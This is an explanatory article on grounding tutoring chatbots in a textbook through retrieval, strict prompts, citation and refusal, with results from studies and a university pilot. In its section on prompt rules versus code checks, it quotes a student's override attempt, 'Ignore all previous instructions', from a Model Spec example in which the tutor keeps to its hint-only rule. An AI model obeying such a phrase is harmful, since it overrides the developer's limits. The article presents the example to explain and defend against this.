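# Grounding a teaching chatbot in a reference text: restriction, citation, refusal and their failures

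## What it means to ground a tutor in a text

A grounded tutor is a chatbot that answers students' questions from one text, called the reference text, such as the course textbook or a lecturer's notes. A general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT can answer from anything it learned in training. To ground a chatbot, a teacher or developer gives it the reference text and three rules: answer only from that text, cite where in the text the answer comes from, and decline the question if the text doesn't answer it.

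*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes a working example, CourseChat, which was piloted at the University of Lethbridge's business school. CourseChat covers six course offerings, each with its own store of textbook and lecture material. Students already had Copilot and Gemini, but the school wanted help that stayed close to the assigned reading.

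### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model writes the tutor's answers. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusted in training until the model predicted its training text well. The model's own knowledge is stored in these parameters, which contain no readable list of facts and no dependable record of which book a fact came from.

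"All the text so far" includes more than the student typed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. Ahead of the student's first message comes one with standing instructions from the teacher or developer, which the student usually doesn't see. The common name for it is the system prompt. (OpenAI keeps "system" for its own messages and calls this one the developer message.)

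A teacher can put textbook pages into that list too, but the parameters stay where they were. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, wrote the probability of the next token as

p_θ(y_i | x, z, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

where x is the question, z is a passage from the supplied text, the y's are the tokens of the answer so far, and θ stands for the parameters. The passage is one input among several, and θ is at work in every step. Their experiments showed the effect. On questions for which none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, their model was still right 11.8% of the time; a system that could only copy from the documents would have scored zero. When the model wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it leaned on one document for the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, then completed the title with little help from any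 document.

That model was tiny by current standards, but CourseChat's present model, Llama 3.1 8B, has shown the same behaviour. When Shapiro and Lindemann gave it a fixed set of course passages, it attributed an equation to an exercise that did not contain it.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose page 212 of a statistics textbook defines a p-value as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect, for instance that a new drug works no better than a placebo. A student who has just run a test asks the tutor, "My p-value is 0.03. What does that tell me?"

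Before term began, the developer split the book into passages and indexed them. The software now searches that index for passages that fit the question, ranking them by meaning, wording or both. Suppose it returns the definition on page 212, a worked example from page 214 and a less useful table from the appendix. It combines these with the system prompt and the student's question and sends everything to the model. The model writes that, if there were no effect, a result at least this extreme would occur about 3 times in 100, and adds a marker for page 212. The software turns the marker into a link. In CourseChat, such a link opens a card with the excerpt and any chapter or page details the system has.

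In this arrangement the model receives only the passages the search returns. If the search misses page 212, the tutor has to work without the definition or rely on the model's training. With a short handout, a developer can skip the search and supply the whole text. CourseChat also shows students a relevance score, which measures how well each passage matches the question, but a student could easily mistake it for the chance that the answer is right.

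Lewis and colleagues gave the name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, to search followed by generation. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and trained the part that encodes the question together with the part that writes the answer. Two years later, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a simpler method, with no joint training, in which the text found by an off-the-shelf search system was pasted next to the question. CourseChat follows this simpler pattern, so when a lecturer uploads a new chapter, the search has new text to find but the model doesn't change.

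### The three rules and their purposes

A teacher might write the rules into the system prompt like this: *Answer only from the passages below. Give the page for each claim. If the passages do not answer the question, tell the student so.*

The first rule is partly about accuracy. A model's own knowledge needs a check on topics such as p-values, which people often get wrong. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings in every group, including statisticians and people who teach research methods. The text a model is trained on presumably contains the wrong definition many times, and page 212 gives the model a correct one.

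The rule also keeps the tutor consistent with the course. Textbooks differ in notation, topic order and what they leave out, often without any of them being wrong, and the student's exam will be based on the assigned one. CourseChat even keeps separate collections for two sections of the same course when their instructors assign different material.

Citation lets a student check the answer. One who doubts the "3 times in 100" can open page 212 and read one sentence. Without the page number, the student would have to search the book or already know enough statistics to judge the answer.

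Refusal applies when the first rule leaves the model with nothing to write. If the student asks about Bayes factors, a different way of weighing evidence, and the textbook doesn't cover them, a capable model can still produce a fluent paragraph. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on refusal, lists insufficient context among the reasons a system should decline. It also describes a halfway form, in which the model writes that it cannot answer and then guesses. In a tutor, that guess brings back the material the first rule was meant to keep out. A tutor can also fail by declining a question that the book does answer.

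### True, grounded, correctly cited, useful

It is easy to assume that an answer with a page number is a good answer. Four separate properties are involved. An answer is true if it fits the facts, and grounded if the supplied text supports its claims. It is correctly cited if the cited passage supports the claim attached to it. It is useful for learning if the student can later do more without help. Here are some possible replies to the question about p = 0.03:

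| Reply | True | Grounded | Correctly cited | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With no real effect, a result at least this extreme would turn up about 3 times in 100 (p. 212)." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The same sentence, citing p. 198, on sampling | Yes | Yes | No | Less so, since the student can't check it |
| "The value may also be small because someone ran many tests and reported the best one." | Yes | No, if the book never mentions it | No citation | Yes |
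| "Imagine 1,000 trials of a drug that does nothing. About 30 would give a result this extreme." | Yes | In part: the idea is in the book, the numbers are not | No citation | Yes |
| "There is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true (p. 212)." | No | No | No | No |

The last reply is the most worrying because it has a real page number and sounds like the definition. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains the error: the calculation assumes that the hypothesis is true, so its result can't be the probability that the hypothesis is true. People use "hallucination" both for false claims and for claims that the supplied text does not support. The reply about running many tests is a hallucination only in the second sense. Greenland and colleagues make the same point, and a teacher might welcome it, but a tutor that strictly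 follows the first rule will leave it out.

A grounded answer can also be false, because the reference text can be wrong. Suppose the same student takes a psychology course whose tutor draws on an introductory psychology textbook. Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues (2019), in *Failing Grade*, examined 30 such books and found that 89% of those that defined or explained statistical significance did so incorrectly. *Concise, Simple, and Not Wrong* describes the usual mistake as calling a result significant when the odds that it happened by chance are under five percent. Greenland and colleagues say this interpretation is backwards, since the p-value is computed on the assumption that chance alone was at work. The psychology tutor could repeat the mistake, cite the right page and satisfy all three rules, while the statistics tutor gave the same student the correct account. Cassidy and colleagues,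 quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Textbook Analysis Uncovers Erroneous Explanations of Statistical Significance*, suggest that students "may be accurately recalling incorrect pedagogy", and a grounded tutor would be doing much the same. The first rule forbids the model from using its own knowledge, even if that includes the correct definition, so whoever picks the reference text takes on most of the responsibility for whether the answers are true.

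Working citations are poor evidence that a chatbot's answer is correct or grounded in its sources. Shapiro and Lindemann audited ten live requests to CourseChat. Every citation led to a real source, but only three replies were fully supported. In four other cases, the search missed evidence that was in the collection. Two replies contradicted their source, and one was partly grounded. Shapiro and Lindemann chose the requests as diagnostics, so the audit doesn't give a general error rate.

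Usefulness is the loosest of the four and the hardest to test. The imagined drug trials in the table are ordinary good teaching, but a strict checker might reject them. When Shapiro and Lindemann tried a classifier that tests whether a source supports a sentence, it labelled a hypothetical teaching example neutral, meaning neither supported nor contradicted. A true, grounded, well-cited answer may also do the student's thinking for them. Shapiro and Lindemann point to a trial by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics, in which students with a largely unrestricted chatbot did better during practice, then worse than the no-AI group in an exam without it.

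### Rules in a prompt and checks in code

All three rules so far are sentences in a system prompt. The model processes them like the rest of its input, and they work because the model's maker trained it to follow such sentences. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's. In one example in the *Model Spec*, the developer tells a tutor to give only hints, the student writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and demands the full solution, and the correct response is to keep giving hints.

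That is the intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a target and gives reasons why the company's models miss it. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right output in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested compliance with 596 short conversations. GPT-4o, from 2024, complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures cover the whole Model Spec, from tone to safety, and the prompts were everyday ones with no tricks, so they don't measure how often a tutor would keep to its textbook. They do suggest that a model will usually, but not always, behave as intended.

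Small models may do worse. *StateWise* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, the model CourseChat runs, followed 79% of the constraints in force during ordinary chat, and that this share fell as conversations went on. Compliance can also change even if the prompt stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how well leading models apply written eligibility rules, and several results failed to replicate six weeks later with the same prompt and test setup.

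A check in code, by contrast, runs every time, whatever the model writes. Anthropic makes this distinction in its guide to Claude Code, a programming tool, where developers can attach commands that always run at set points without relying on the model to run them. CourseChat divides the work similarly. Its tutoring tone and its habit of answering with questions come from the system prompt, while code enforces the boundary between courses. The software searches only the selected course's collection, so it never gives the model a passage from another course. All 400 checks of that boundary, across five courses, passed.

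Code can enforce parts of the three rules. If no passage scores above a set threshold, the software can send a fixed refusal without calling the model. It can also check that a cited page exists and that a quotation matches the page letter for letter, but comparing strings cannot show whether an explanation kept the quotation's meaning.

Shapiro and Lindemann ran into this limit when they tested a version of Qwen3.6, a newer and larger model, on twelve fixed cases. The model had to list its sources with exact quotations before answering, and the software withheld any reply that failed the check. It withheld three replies, including one that answered a question the passages did cover. The other nine passed, but one of them had turned a qualified benefit of holding cash into a guarantee. Similarly, a statistics tutor could quote a sentence that the software confirms is on page 212, then wrongly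 tell the student that there is a 3% chance the null hypothesis is true.

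## Finding the right passage

Whether page 212 reaches the model depends on how the developer splits the book into passages and how the search ranks them. If the model accepts long inputs, the developer can skip both steps and supply the whole book.

### Cutting the text

The simplest method cuts the text at a fixed length, which *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) puts at 256 to 512 tokens in typical systems. A cut can land in the middle of a sentence, a proof or a table, so developers often let neighbouring passages overlap. The alternative is to follow the book's structure. *TechRAG* (2026), a system for answering questions from technical papers, builds its passages from whole paragraphs, aims for about 3,500 characters per passage and never lets a passage cross a section boundary. It also stores the section label and page range with each passage, which a tutor needs to cite a page.

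Suppose the paragraph after the definition on page 212 adds that the calculation assumes the observations are independent. If a cut falls between the two paragraphs, the definition goes into one passage and the assumption into the next. A question about the meaning of p = 0.03 resembles the definition far more than the assumption, so the search may return the definition alone. *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (2026) points out that no search method can return an answer as one unit once a cut has split it.

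Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, compared 36 ways of splitting text into passages across six subjects. A judge model scored how well each of the top five passages supported a reference answer. The best method overall grouped neighbouring paragraphs in pairs, with each pair sharing one paragraph with the next. It ranked a fully supporting passage first for 24% of questions and somewhere in the top five for 59%. It also did best in mathematics, where definitions, theorems and proofs often run across adjacent paragraphs. Splitting the text every 100 characters ranked a fully supporting passage first for only 2–3% of questions.

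A hundred characters is shorter than many sentences, though, so that baseline was easy to beat. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski et al., 2026) tested a more common fixed size of 512, with an overlap of 50, and the gap nearly closed. The top five results included a relevant passage for 87.7% of questions, against 89.4% for the best method that ran on all eleven datasets. Fixed-length cutting took under a second per dataset, while some of the more computationally intensive methods hadn't finished after 48 hours. However, it found a smaller share of all the relevant passages (45% against 54% in the top ten), which matters when an answer is spread over several pages. The overlap may also be unnecessary. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that it made indexing more resource-intensive with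 no measurable benefit, but tested this on only one set of general-knowledge questions.

Cutting the text into passages also removes each passage's context. A paragraph that begins "In this case the test is invalid" no longer shows which test is invalid. An easy remedy is to put the chain of headings, such as "Hypothesis tests > P-values", at the top of every passage. In *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes*, removing these headings changed the top result for 86.9% of queries, which is a large effect, though a different result isn't always better. *Three Sides of Retrieval* describes a system that also compares the question with the headings and loads the full section under any that match.

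A row from a statistical table is hard to interpret without its column headings, so *Vision-Guided Chunking Is All You Need* (2025) makes each row a passage and repeats the headings in it. Shapiro and Lindemann recommend an extra numerical check of scanned tables and formulas, since software can extract a page and still get its numbers or layout wrong. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026), rows of dots from contents pages remained after cleaning and cluttered the search results.

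### Searching by words and by meaning

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The usual formula, BM25, gives more weight to words that are rare in the book and adjusts for length, so that long passages don't rank higher just because they contain more words. Keyword search works well when students use the book's terms. "What is the Bonferroni correction?" will probably find the right page, because few other pages contain "Bonferroni". But "Could my result just be a fluke?" shares almost no useful words with page 212, so the search may miss that page.

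Embedding search copes better with the fluke question. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to hundreds or thousands, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software computes a vector for every passage in advance and one for each question as it arrives. It then ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

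Here q is the question's vector and c is the passage's. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. But a passage can be on the right topic without answering the question. For example, p-values, significance levels and confidence intervals are close in meaning, so a search for one may return a passage about another.

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. Their raw scores are on unrelated scales, so adding them up makes little sense. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed ignoring the scores and using only each passage's rank:

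score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

The sum has one term for each search. Suppose a student asks what a p-value of 0.03 means. An appendix table repeats "p-value" in every row, so keyword search ranks it 1st, while embedding search ranks it 8th. The definition on page 212 ranks 3rd in keyword search and 2nd in embedding search.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
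| Appendix table | 1 | 8 | 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311 |
| Definition, p. 212 | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |

The definition wins because of the constant 60. Without it, the table would win by 1.125 to 0.833, since a first place would count for twice as much as a second. Cormack and colleagues added the constant to limit the influence of a single search that ranks something unusually high. They chose 60 in a pilot and found that the exact value hardly mattered. But if the student had needed the appendix table, the definition would still have won with its two fairly good ranks, even though one search had correctly put the table first. Sending the model several passages reduces that risk.

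Some systems, CourseChat among them, then apply a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each leading passage and reorders the list.

### A test on a mathematics textbook

In *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on a 628-page undergraduate mathematics book. They treated each page as a passage, had GPT-4o mini write a question and answer for each, and kept 477 pairs after a manual review. Each method then had to find the page each question came from.

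| Search method | Right page first | In top 3 | In top 5 | In top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large (best embedding model) | 68.6% | 91.0% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| BM25 (keywords) | 57.9% | 78.0% | 85.5% | 92.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 54.9% | 81.1% | 89.3% | 93.3% |
| multilingual-e5 (weakest embedding model) | 45.7% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 87.0% |

BM25, which needs no training, beat two of the five embedding models. The test questions probably favored BM25, because they shared 72% of their words with the source page. Questions from real students, who often don't know the term they are looking for, would share fewer.

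Chen and colleagues also tried GraphRAG, in which a language model first reads the book and builds a network of its concepts and the relations between them. The search then returns parts of that network, with summaries, instead of a ranked list of pages. It reached the right page for 84.5% or 91.4% of questions, depending on the language model used, but sent about 47,000 tokens per question, against 3,700 for five ordinary pages. GraphRAG's designers built it for broad questions, such as how two ideas relate across chapters. The test used only questions about single pages, so it shows that GraphRAG is a poor way to look up a definition but doesn't measure how well it handles broad questions.

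The effect on the answers was smaller. Chen and colleagues scored them by word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, scored 0.475 without the book, 0.514 to 0.552 with ordinary search and about 0.52 with GraphRAG. Retrieving ten pages instead of one raised the best search's success rate from 68.6% to 99.4%, but the answer score only from 0.523 to 0.547. The model probably knew much of the material already, and word overlap can't show whether an answer came from the page. With Qwen3.5-35B, a newer open model that did worse without the book, search raised the score from 0.276 to 0.384.

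Reranking the search results with GPT-4o mini put the right page first less often (59.3% of the time, down from 68.6%), and the model sometimes listed page numbers that the search hadn't returned. Chen and colleagues suggest trying a model trained specifically for reranking, which CourseChat has.

When the best search put the wrong page first, that page was within two pages of the right one in 46% of cases and in a different chapter in 35%. Chen and colleagues argue that near misses still have teaching value, since the page before a proof may state the theorem. That is fair for a student who is browsing, but a tutor that may answer only from the supplied text can't give a definition on page 212 if it gets only page 211. Chen and colleagues also suggest sending the neighbouring pages, which would fix many of these near misses.

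### Searching the book's own index

A textbook usually has an index, which a chatbot can search to find the right passage. Furst and Venkateshwaran (2026), in *Stan*, describe a thermodynamics assistant that searches about 1,500 index entries and uses no embeddings. They reasoned that an expert had already recorded where each concept appears, so splitting the text into chunks and tuning a similarity search would add work for no clear benefit.

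When a student types "Explain fugacity", a simple pattern-matching program picks out "fugacity". Llama 3.1 8B, the same small model that CourseChat runs, adds related terms such as "chemical potential". Stan looks up both sets of terms and keeps the higher score for each index entry. An earlier version took a weighted average. Like rank fusion, this pushed down good matches that only one method had found. The score for "fugacity coefficient", for example, fell from 21 to 6.3, below the cut-off.

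The model receives the top five entries with their page numbers and section titles, but not the text of those pages. Stan's reply to the fugacity question began by defining fugacity as a measure of a component's tendency to escape from a system. That definition isn't in the five entries, so it came from the model's own knowledge, even though the system prompt restricted it to the supplied context. Stan's page references are therefore much better grounded than its explanations. A developer could fix this by using the index to find the pages and then giving the model their text.

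Furst and Venkateshwaran haven't yet evaluated Stan systematically. They warn that a published index may be under copyright and advise asking the publisher or having the instructor write a topic list.

### Supplying the whole book

Many books now fit into a single input. At the number of tokens per page in Chen and colleagues' test, all 628 pages would take roughly 465,000 tokens, and *SCOUT* (2026) describes a limit of one million as standard among leading commercial models. Including the whole book removes the risk of splitting the text in a bad place or missing a page, but the model then has to process about 125 times as much text per question as it would with a search that returns five pages.

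Current models are very good at finding a few clear facts in a long input. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues hid pairs of related facts among unrelated sentences, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly with inputs of up to a million characters. Models are less reliable on harder tasks. In *LEAPS* (2026), scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tended to fall as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led on most of the tasks, but its scores dropped sharply as the tasks got harder.

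Banerjee and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly. Five models answered questions about research papers, using either eleven whole papers or the three paragraphs that a search ranked highest. All five scored higher with the whole papers, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. With search, they declined 24–40% of the questions that could be answered from the papers, compared with 13–18% with the full text. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 38 such questions and three paragraphs is very little text. Search did worse partly because the questions identified a paper by its author or a few words of its title, which single paragraphs rarely contain. Adding titles and abstracts back to the paragraphs helped four of the five models, which is some evidence for keeping headings with passages.

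Search is particularly unreliable when the answer is spread across several passages, as when a student asks how the assumptions of two statistical tests differ. In a separate test on news articles, the top ten passages included at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

More text isn't always better, however. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) reports that in LaRA, an earlier benchmark, whole documents worked better for reasoning and comparison, but search worked better for refusing when the text held no answer. This fits Banerjee and colleagues' finding that a model declines more often when it sees less text, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which used long output from a geochemistry simulator, giving GPT-5.4 a larger share of the output lowered its accuracy from 64.9% to 59.5%. The older GPT-5.1 improved, from 35.1%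 to 43.2%. With 37 questions, neither change in accuracy means much, but the larger share did more than double GPT-5.4's token use.

Supplying the whole text may not be an option with a small model. Bennani found that answers from an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model got worse beyond about 2,500 tokens of supplied text. Software can also shorten the input. When Furst and Venkateshwaran gave Stan's model lecture transcripts of about 13,000 tokens, a default setting cut them to 2,048 without an error message. The model still produced tidy summaries, some with invented content.

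A middle course is to let the model run its own searches. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, gave AI agents books as files to search and read. With a single book, OpenAI's Codex did equally well with and without a prepared index of chapter descriptions. With twenty books, the index raised its score on open questions in English from 0.26 to 0.46.

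For a strong model and a single textbook, supplying the whole book is a reasonable first choice if the cost is acceptable. Small local models and courses with a large collection of material still need search. Using search to pick a chapter, then supplying the whole chapter, would avoid many badly cut passages and cost much less than supplying everything.

### Filters and minimum scores

In CourseChat, an instructor can restrict the tutor to one module or chapter, so the search considers only passages with that label. This keeps out similar material from other chapters, but it can also exclude the right answer. If nothing in the module qualifies, the software may search the rest of the course, and it reports when it does.

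Each course also has a minimum relevance score. The software drops any passage below it, so the model doesn't base an answer on a weak match. Students can raise the minimum but not lower it. If it is too high, the software also drops good passages.

Follow-up questions such as "Can you show me that with numbers?" cause a different problem because they don't name a topic to search for. CourseChat's software works out the topic from the recent conversation and searches for that. In five courses, this raised the share of follow-ups matched to the right topic from 23–40% to 90–100%, with no change to the language model.

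### How search failures look to a student

Sometimes the tutor declines a question that the book answers. In 400 test turns across those five courses, CourseChat found no qualifying passage 93 times. Only 12 of these were intended refusals, for questions outside a locked module. Another 15 were follow-ups to quiz questions, and the remaining 66 covered 24 topics. When Shapiro and Lindemann searched for the same topics in cleaner wording, they found material on 19 of them. Modestly expanding the search terms retrieved passages for 11 of the 24 original questions without lowering the minimum score. Search also missed some passages in DeclineCraft, a study of refusal, where it returned the target passage for 91.0% of answerable questions. A student can't tell a failed search from a real gap in the book, and may conclude that the topic isn't part of the course.

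An answer drawn from a similar but wrong section is harder to notice. Suppose a student is comparing two groups of ten people with a standard two-sample t-test and asks how to find the degrees of freedom, a number the test requires. The search returns the section on the one-sample test, where the rule is the number of observations minus one. The tutor applies that rule to all 20 people, answers 19 and cites the page, but the right answer is 18. The page does support the rule, so a student who checks the citation will miss the mistake unless they notice that the section is about a different test.

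The tutor can also give a definition without its exceptions. Suppose a student measured ten patients three times each and treated the results as 30 separate observations. If the search returns the definition on page 212 without the paragraph on independence, the tutor will explain p = 0.03 correctly but won't warn that the test doesn't suit the data. Every sentence in the answer matches the supplied passage, so a groundedness check would pass it. Someone has to compare the answer with the full page to catch the omission.

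## Telling the model to use only the text

Once the search supplies page 212, the system prompt determines how far the model may depart from it. A loose prompt lets the model use the page as an aid, while a strict one tells it to use nothing else.

### How strict the wording can be

Three teaching systems cover most of the range. *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering* (Levonian, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests several prompts for a mathematics tutor. *Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti and colleagues, 2024) describes a teaching assistant at Georgia Tech that answers from the syllabus, notes and other course documents. *BLADE* (Jayaweera, Huang and Dorr, 2026) includes rules from the system prompt of a tutor at the University of Florida.

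| Prompt | What it tells the model | Outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Levonian and colleagues, low guidance | Examples and language from the textbook section "may be helpful", if relevant | Allowed |
| Levonian and colleagues, high guidance | "Reference content from this textbook section in your response" | Allowed |
| Jill Watson | "Only the above context is used and rephrased to answer the question" | Forbidden by implication |
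| BLADE | "ONLY use information provided in the context—do not use any external knowledge" | Forbidden explicitly |

A strict prompt also needs to let the model decline to answer when the passages don't contain the answer. Jill Watson's prompt tells the model to admit that it doesn't know. The prompt in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) also forbids guessing and specifies the words "I don't know".

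Sterner wording doesn't reliably make a model follow an instruction more closely. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested three strengths of wording, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", on two small models from before 2025. The strongest wording raised Mistral-7B's average score from 45.7 to 49.5 but cut OLMo2-7B's from 45.2 to 30.8. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, some of them much newer, and found that an explicit instruction to report a document faithfully helped most of them but made five worse. A developer therefore has to test the wording on the model that will run the tutor, and test it again after switching models.

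### BLADE's conflicting rules

BLADE serves an undergraduate course on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. It runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its prompt limits it to explaining concepts, finding course material and clarifying logistics, and forbids it from writing code or homework answers.

Two of its rules can conflict. One, which begins "Do your best", tells the model to "try to find an answer" in the lecture transcripts and textbook chapters if a question seems relevant to the course. The other bans external knowledge. When the passages are only half relevant, the first rule pushes the model to answer and the second pushes it to say it has no answer. A careful reader can reconcile them, since the first is about how hard to look and the second is about what to use.

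In one published conversation, a student asked BLADE whether syntactic analysis, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, is used to generate a clickable link for a social engineer (someone who tricks people into giving up information). The question came from a lecture about a bot that thwarts such attackers, in one case by sending a link that reveals who they are. BLADE defined syntactic analysis from the lecture, noted that the context didn't discuss links, and then concluded that syntactic analysis "is not used to generate a clickable link". The supplied text didn't address the question, so it couldn't support that conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. Jayaweera and colleagues present the reply as an example of acknowledging a gap. They tested BLADE in a classroom but didn't evaluate the accuracy of its answers.

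*MAM-AI* (2026) reports figures on this trade-off from a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The developers changed the prompt to stop the model from deflecting questions, then looked at why answers failed an automatic groundedness check. With Google's Gemma 4, failures due to refusal fell from 27 to 7, but failures due to unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

A safer version of BLADE's two rules would put them in order: *Look for the answer in the lecture transcripts and the textbook chapters. If neither contains it, tell the student so, and do not judge whether the student's claim is true.*

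### An early experiment with mathematics questions

Levonian and colleagues wanted to know whether people prefer answers that stay closer to the textbook. They worked with the developers of Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor for middle-school students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. They drew 554 student posts at random from the discussion board of another platform, Math Nation, and kept 51 factual or conceptual questions that made sense on their own, such as "How do I multiply fractions???????" Most of the posts they dropped asked for help with a procedure.

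For each question, an embedding search picked one section of a free prealgebra textbook. GPT-3.5 then answered the question with three prompts: one without the section, the low-guidance prompt and the high-guidance prompt. A fourth prompt instructed it to repeat the question and copy out the most relevant paragraph in full.

Three automatic measures compared each answer with the textbook section. K-F1++ counts shared words regardless of meaning, BERTScore compares the words by their embeddings, and BLEURT compares the texts as wholes using a model trained on human ratings. Scores rose with the level of guidance, so the wording affected groundedness. But the copied paragraphs scored highest on the measures based on individual words, even though they were not adapted to the student.

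Nine educators and designers of educational technology then ranked the other three kinds of answer from best to worst. They preferred the low-guidance answers and ranked the high-guidance answers no better than those produced without a textbook. They also rated how grounded each answer was. High-guidance answers scored highest, while low-guidance answers weren't significantly different from those produced without a textbook, so something other than groundedness must have made the low-guidance answers more appealing.

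Poor search results are one possible cause. Three of the researchers judged that only a third of the retrieved sections were even partially relevant, so the high-guidance prompt often required GPT-3.5 to include material that barely fitted the question. However, relevance didn't predict the rankings. The raters agreed so poorly about relevance that the study could easily have missed a link.

This survey was small, concerned an old model and included no students. None of the ranked prompts forbade outside material. The survey suggests that educators dislike answers that rely heavily on a textbook section, but doesn't show what they would think of a tutor restricted to that section. Henkel, Levonian and colleagues (2024) published a conference version that reports the same survey, so it isn't a replication. Sun and colleagues and Zahraei and colleagues tested much newer models, but they measured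 whether the models followed the text, not which answers people preferred.

### Jill Watson against OpenAI's assistant

Jill Watson uses a strict prompt. For each question, its software retrieves 20 passages and gives the model the best five. If the model declines to answer, the software tries the next five, and so on. This serves the purpose of BLADE's "Do your best" rule without an instruction that pushes the model towards answering. The software then sends the model another request to check whether the passages imply the reply. If they don't, the software adds a warning that confidence is low and that the student should check the answer.

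Taneja and colleagues compared Jill Watson with OpenAI Assistants, a general service that also answers from uploaded files. Four students wrote 150 questions about an AI course, including some that the course documents couldn't answer. Both systems used the same version of GPT-3.5. Human graders passed 76.7% of Jill Watson's answers and 31.3% of the OpenAI service's. They judged 5.7% of Jill Watson's failures to be potentially harmful to students, compared with 16.5% of the OpenAI service's failures.

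The gap is large, but the prompt isn't the only possible cause. Jill Watson also cleaned up the text, searched summaries of the passages and retried after a refusal, and the graders suspected bad search results in 68% of the OpenAI service's failures.

A 2025 Georgia Tech article about the project gives similar overall figures (78.7% against 30.7%) and reports a classroom comparison. All the students could use ChatGPT, but only some also had Jill Watson. Of the students with Jill Watson, 66% earned an A and 3% a C, compared with 62% and 7% of the others. These differences are modest and reflect the whole system, including its availability inside the course, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the restriction itself.

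### How the model's own knowledge gets in

In one of Jill Watson's first classes, before the low-confidence warning was in place, a student asked for introductory resources on the "RPM project". Jill Watson expanded RPM as "Resource Planning and Management". When the student objected, it gave the meaning used in the course, Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test made of visual puzzles. The prompt included an instruction to use only the context, but the model probably filled a gap with a phrase from its training.

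Gap-filling is harder to spot when the result is true. Suppose a student asks whether p = 0.03 is significant, and the retrieved passages define a p-value but don't give the course's cut-off. The model is likely to use 0.05, the usual cut-off. Most students wouldn't notice that this number wasn't in the passages, and the answer would be wrong in a course that uses 0.01.

Outside information can also enter through examples. An invented drug trial with round numbers does little harm, since the student can see that it is an illustration. Citing a real drug and its trial results is riskier, because the student may take the details as fact and attribute them to the textbook.

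The model can also contradict a passage it has been given. In the test of the Zanzibar assistant, the smaller Gemma 3n contradicted the supplied text in 91 answers, compared with 51 for Gemma 4. Some may be misreadings. Others may occur because the model's training points to a different answer, a cause that researchers have studied separately.

### When the text and the model disagree

Early experiments seemed to conflict on how often models follow a passage that contradicts their own answer. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their own answer 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues later found that models followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which recounts both results, attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Longpre's team had swapped names in existing passages, whereas Xie's used fluent text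 that supported the opposing answer. A textbook is much more like the fluent text, which suggests that a tutor will usually follow its textbook.

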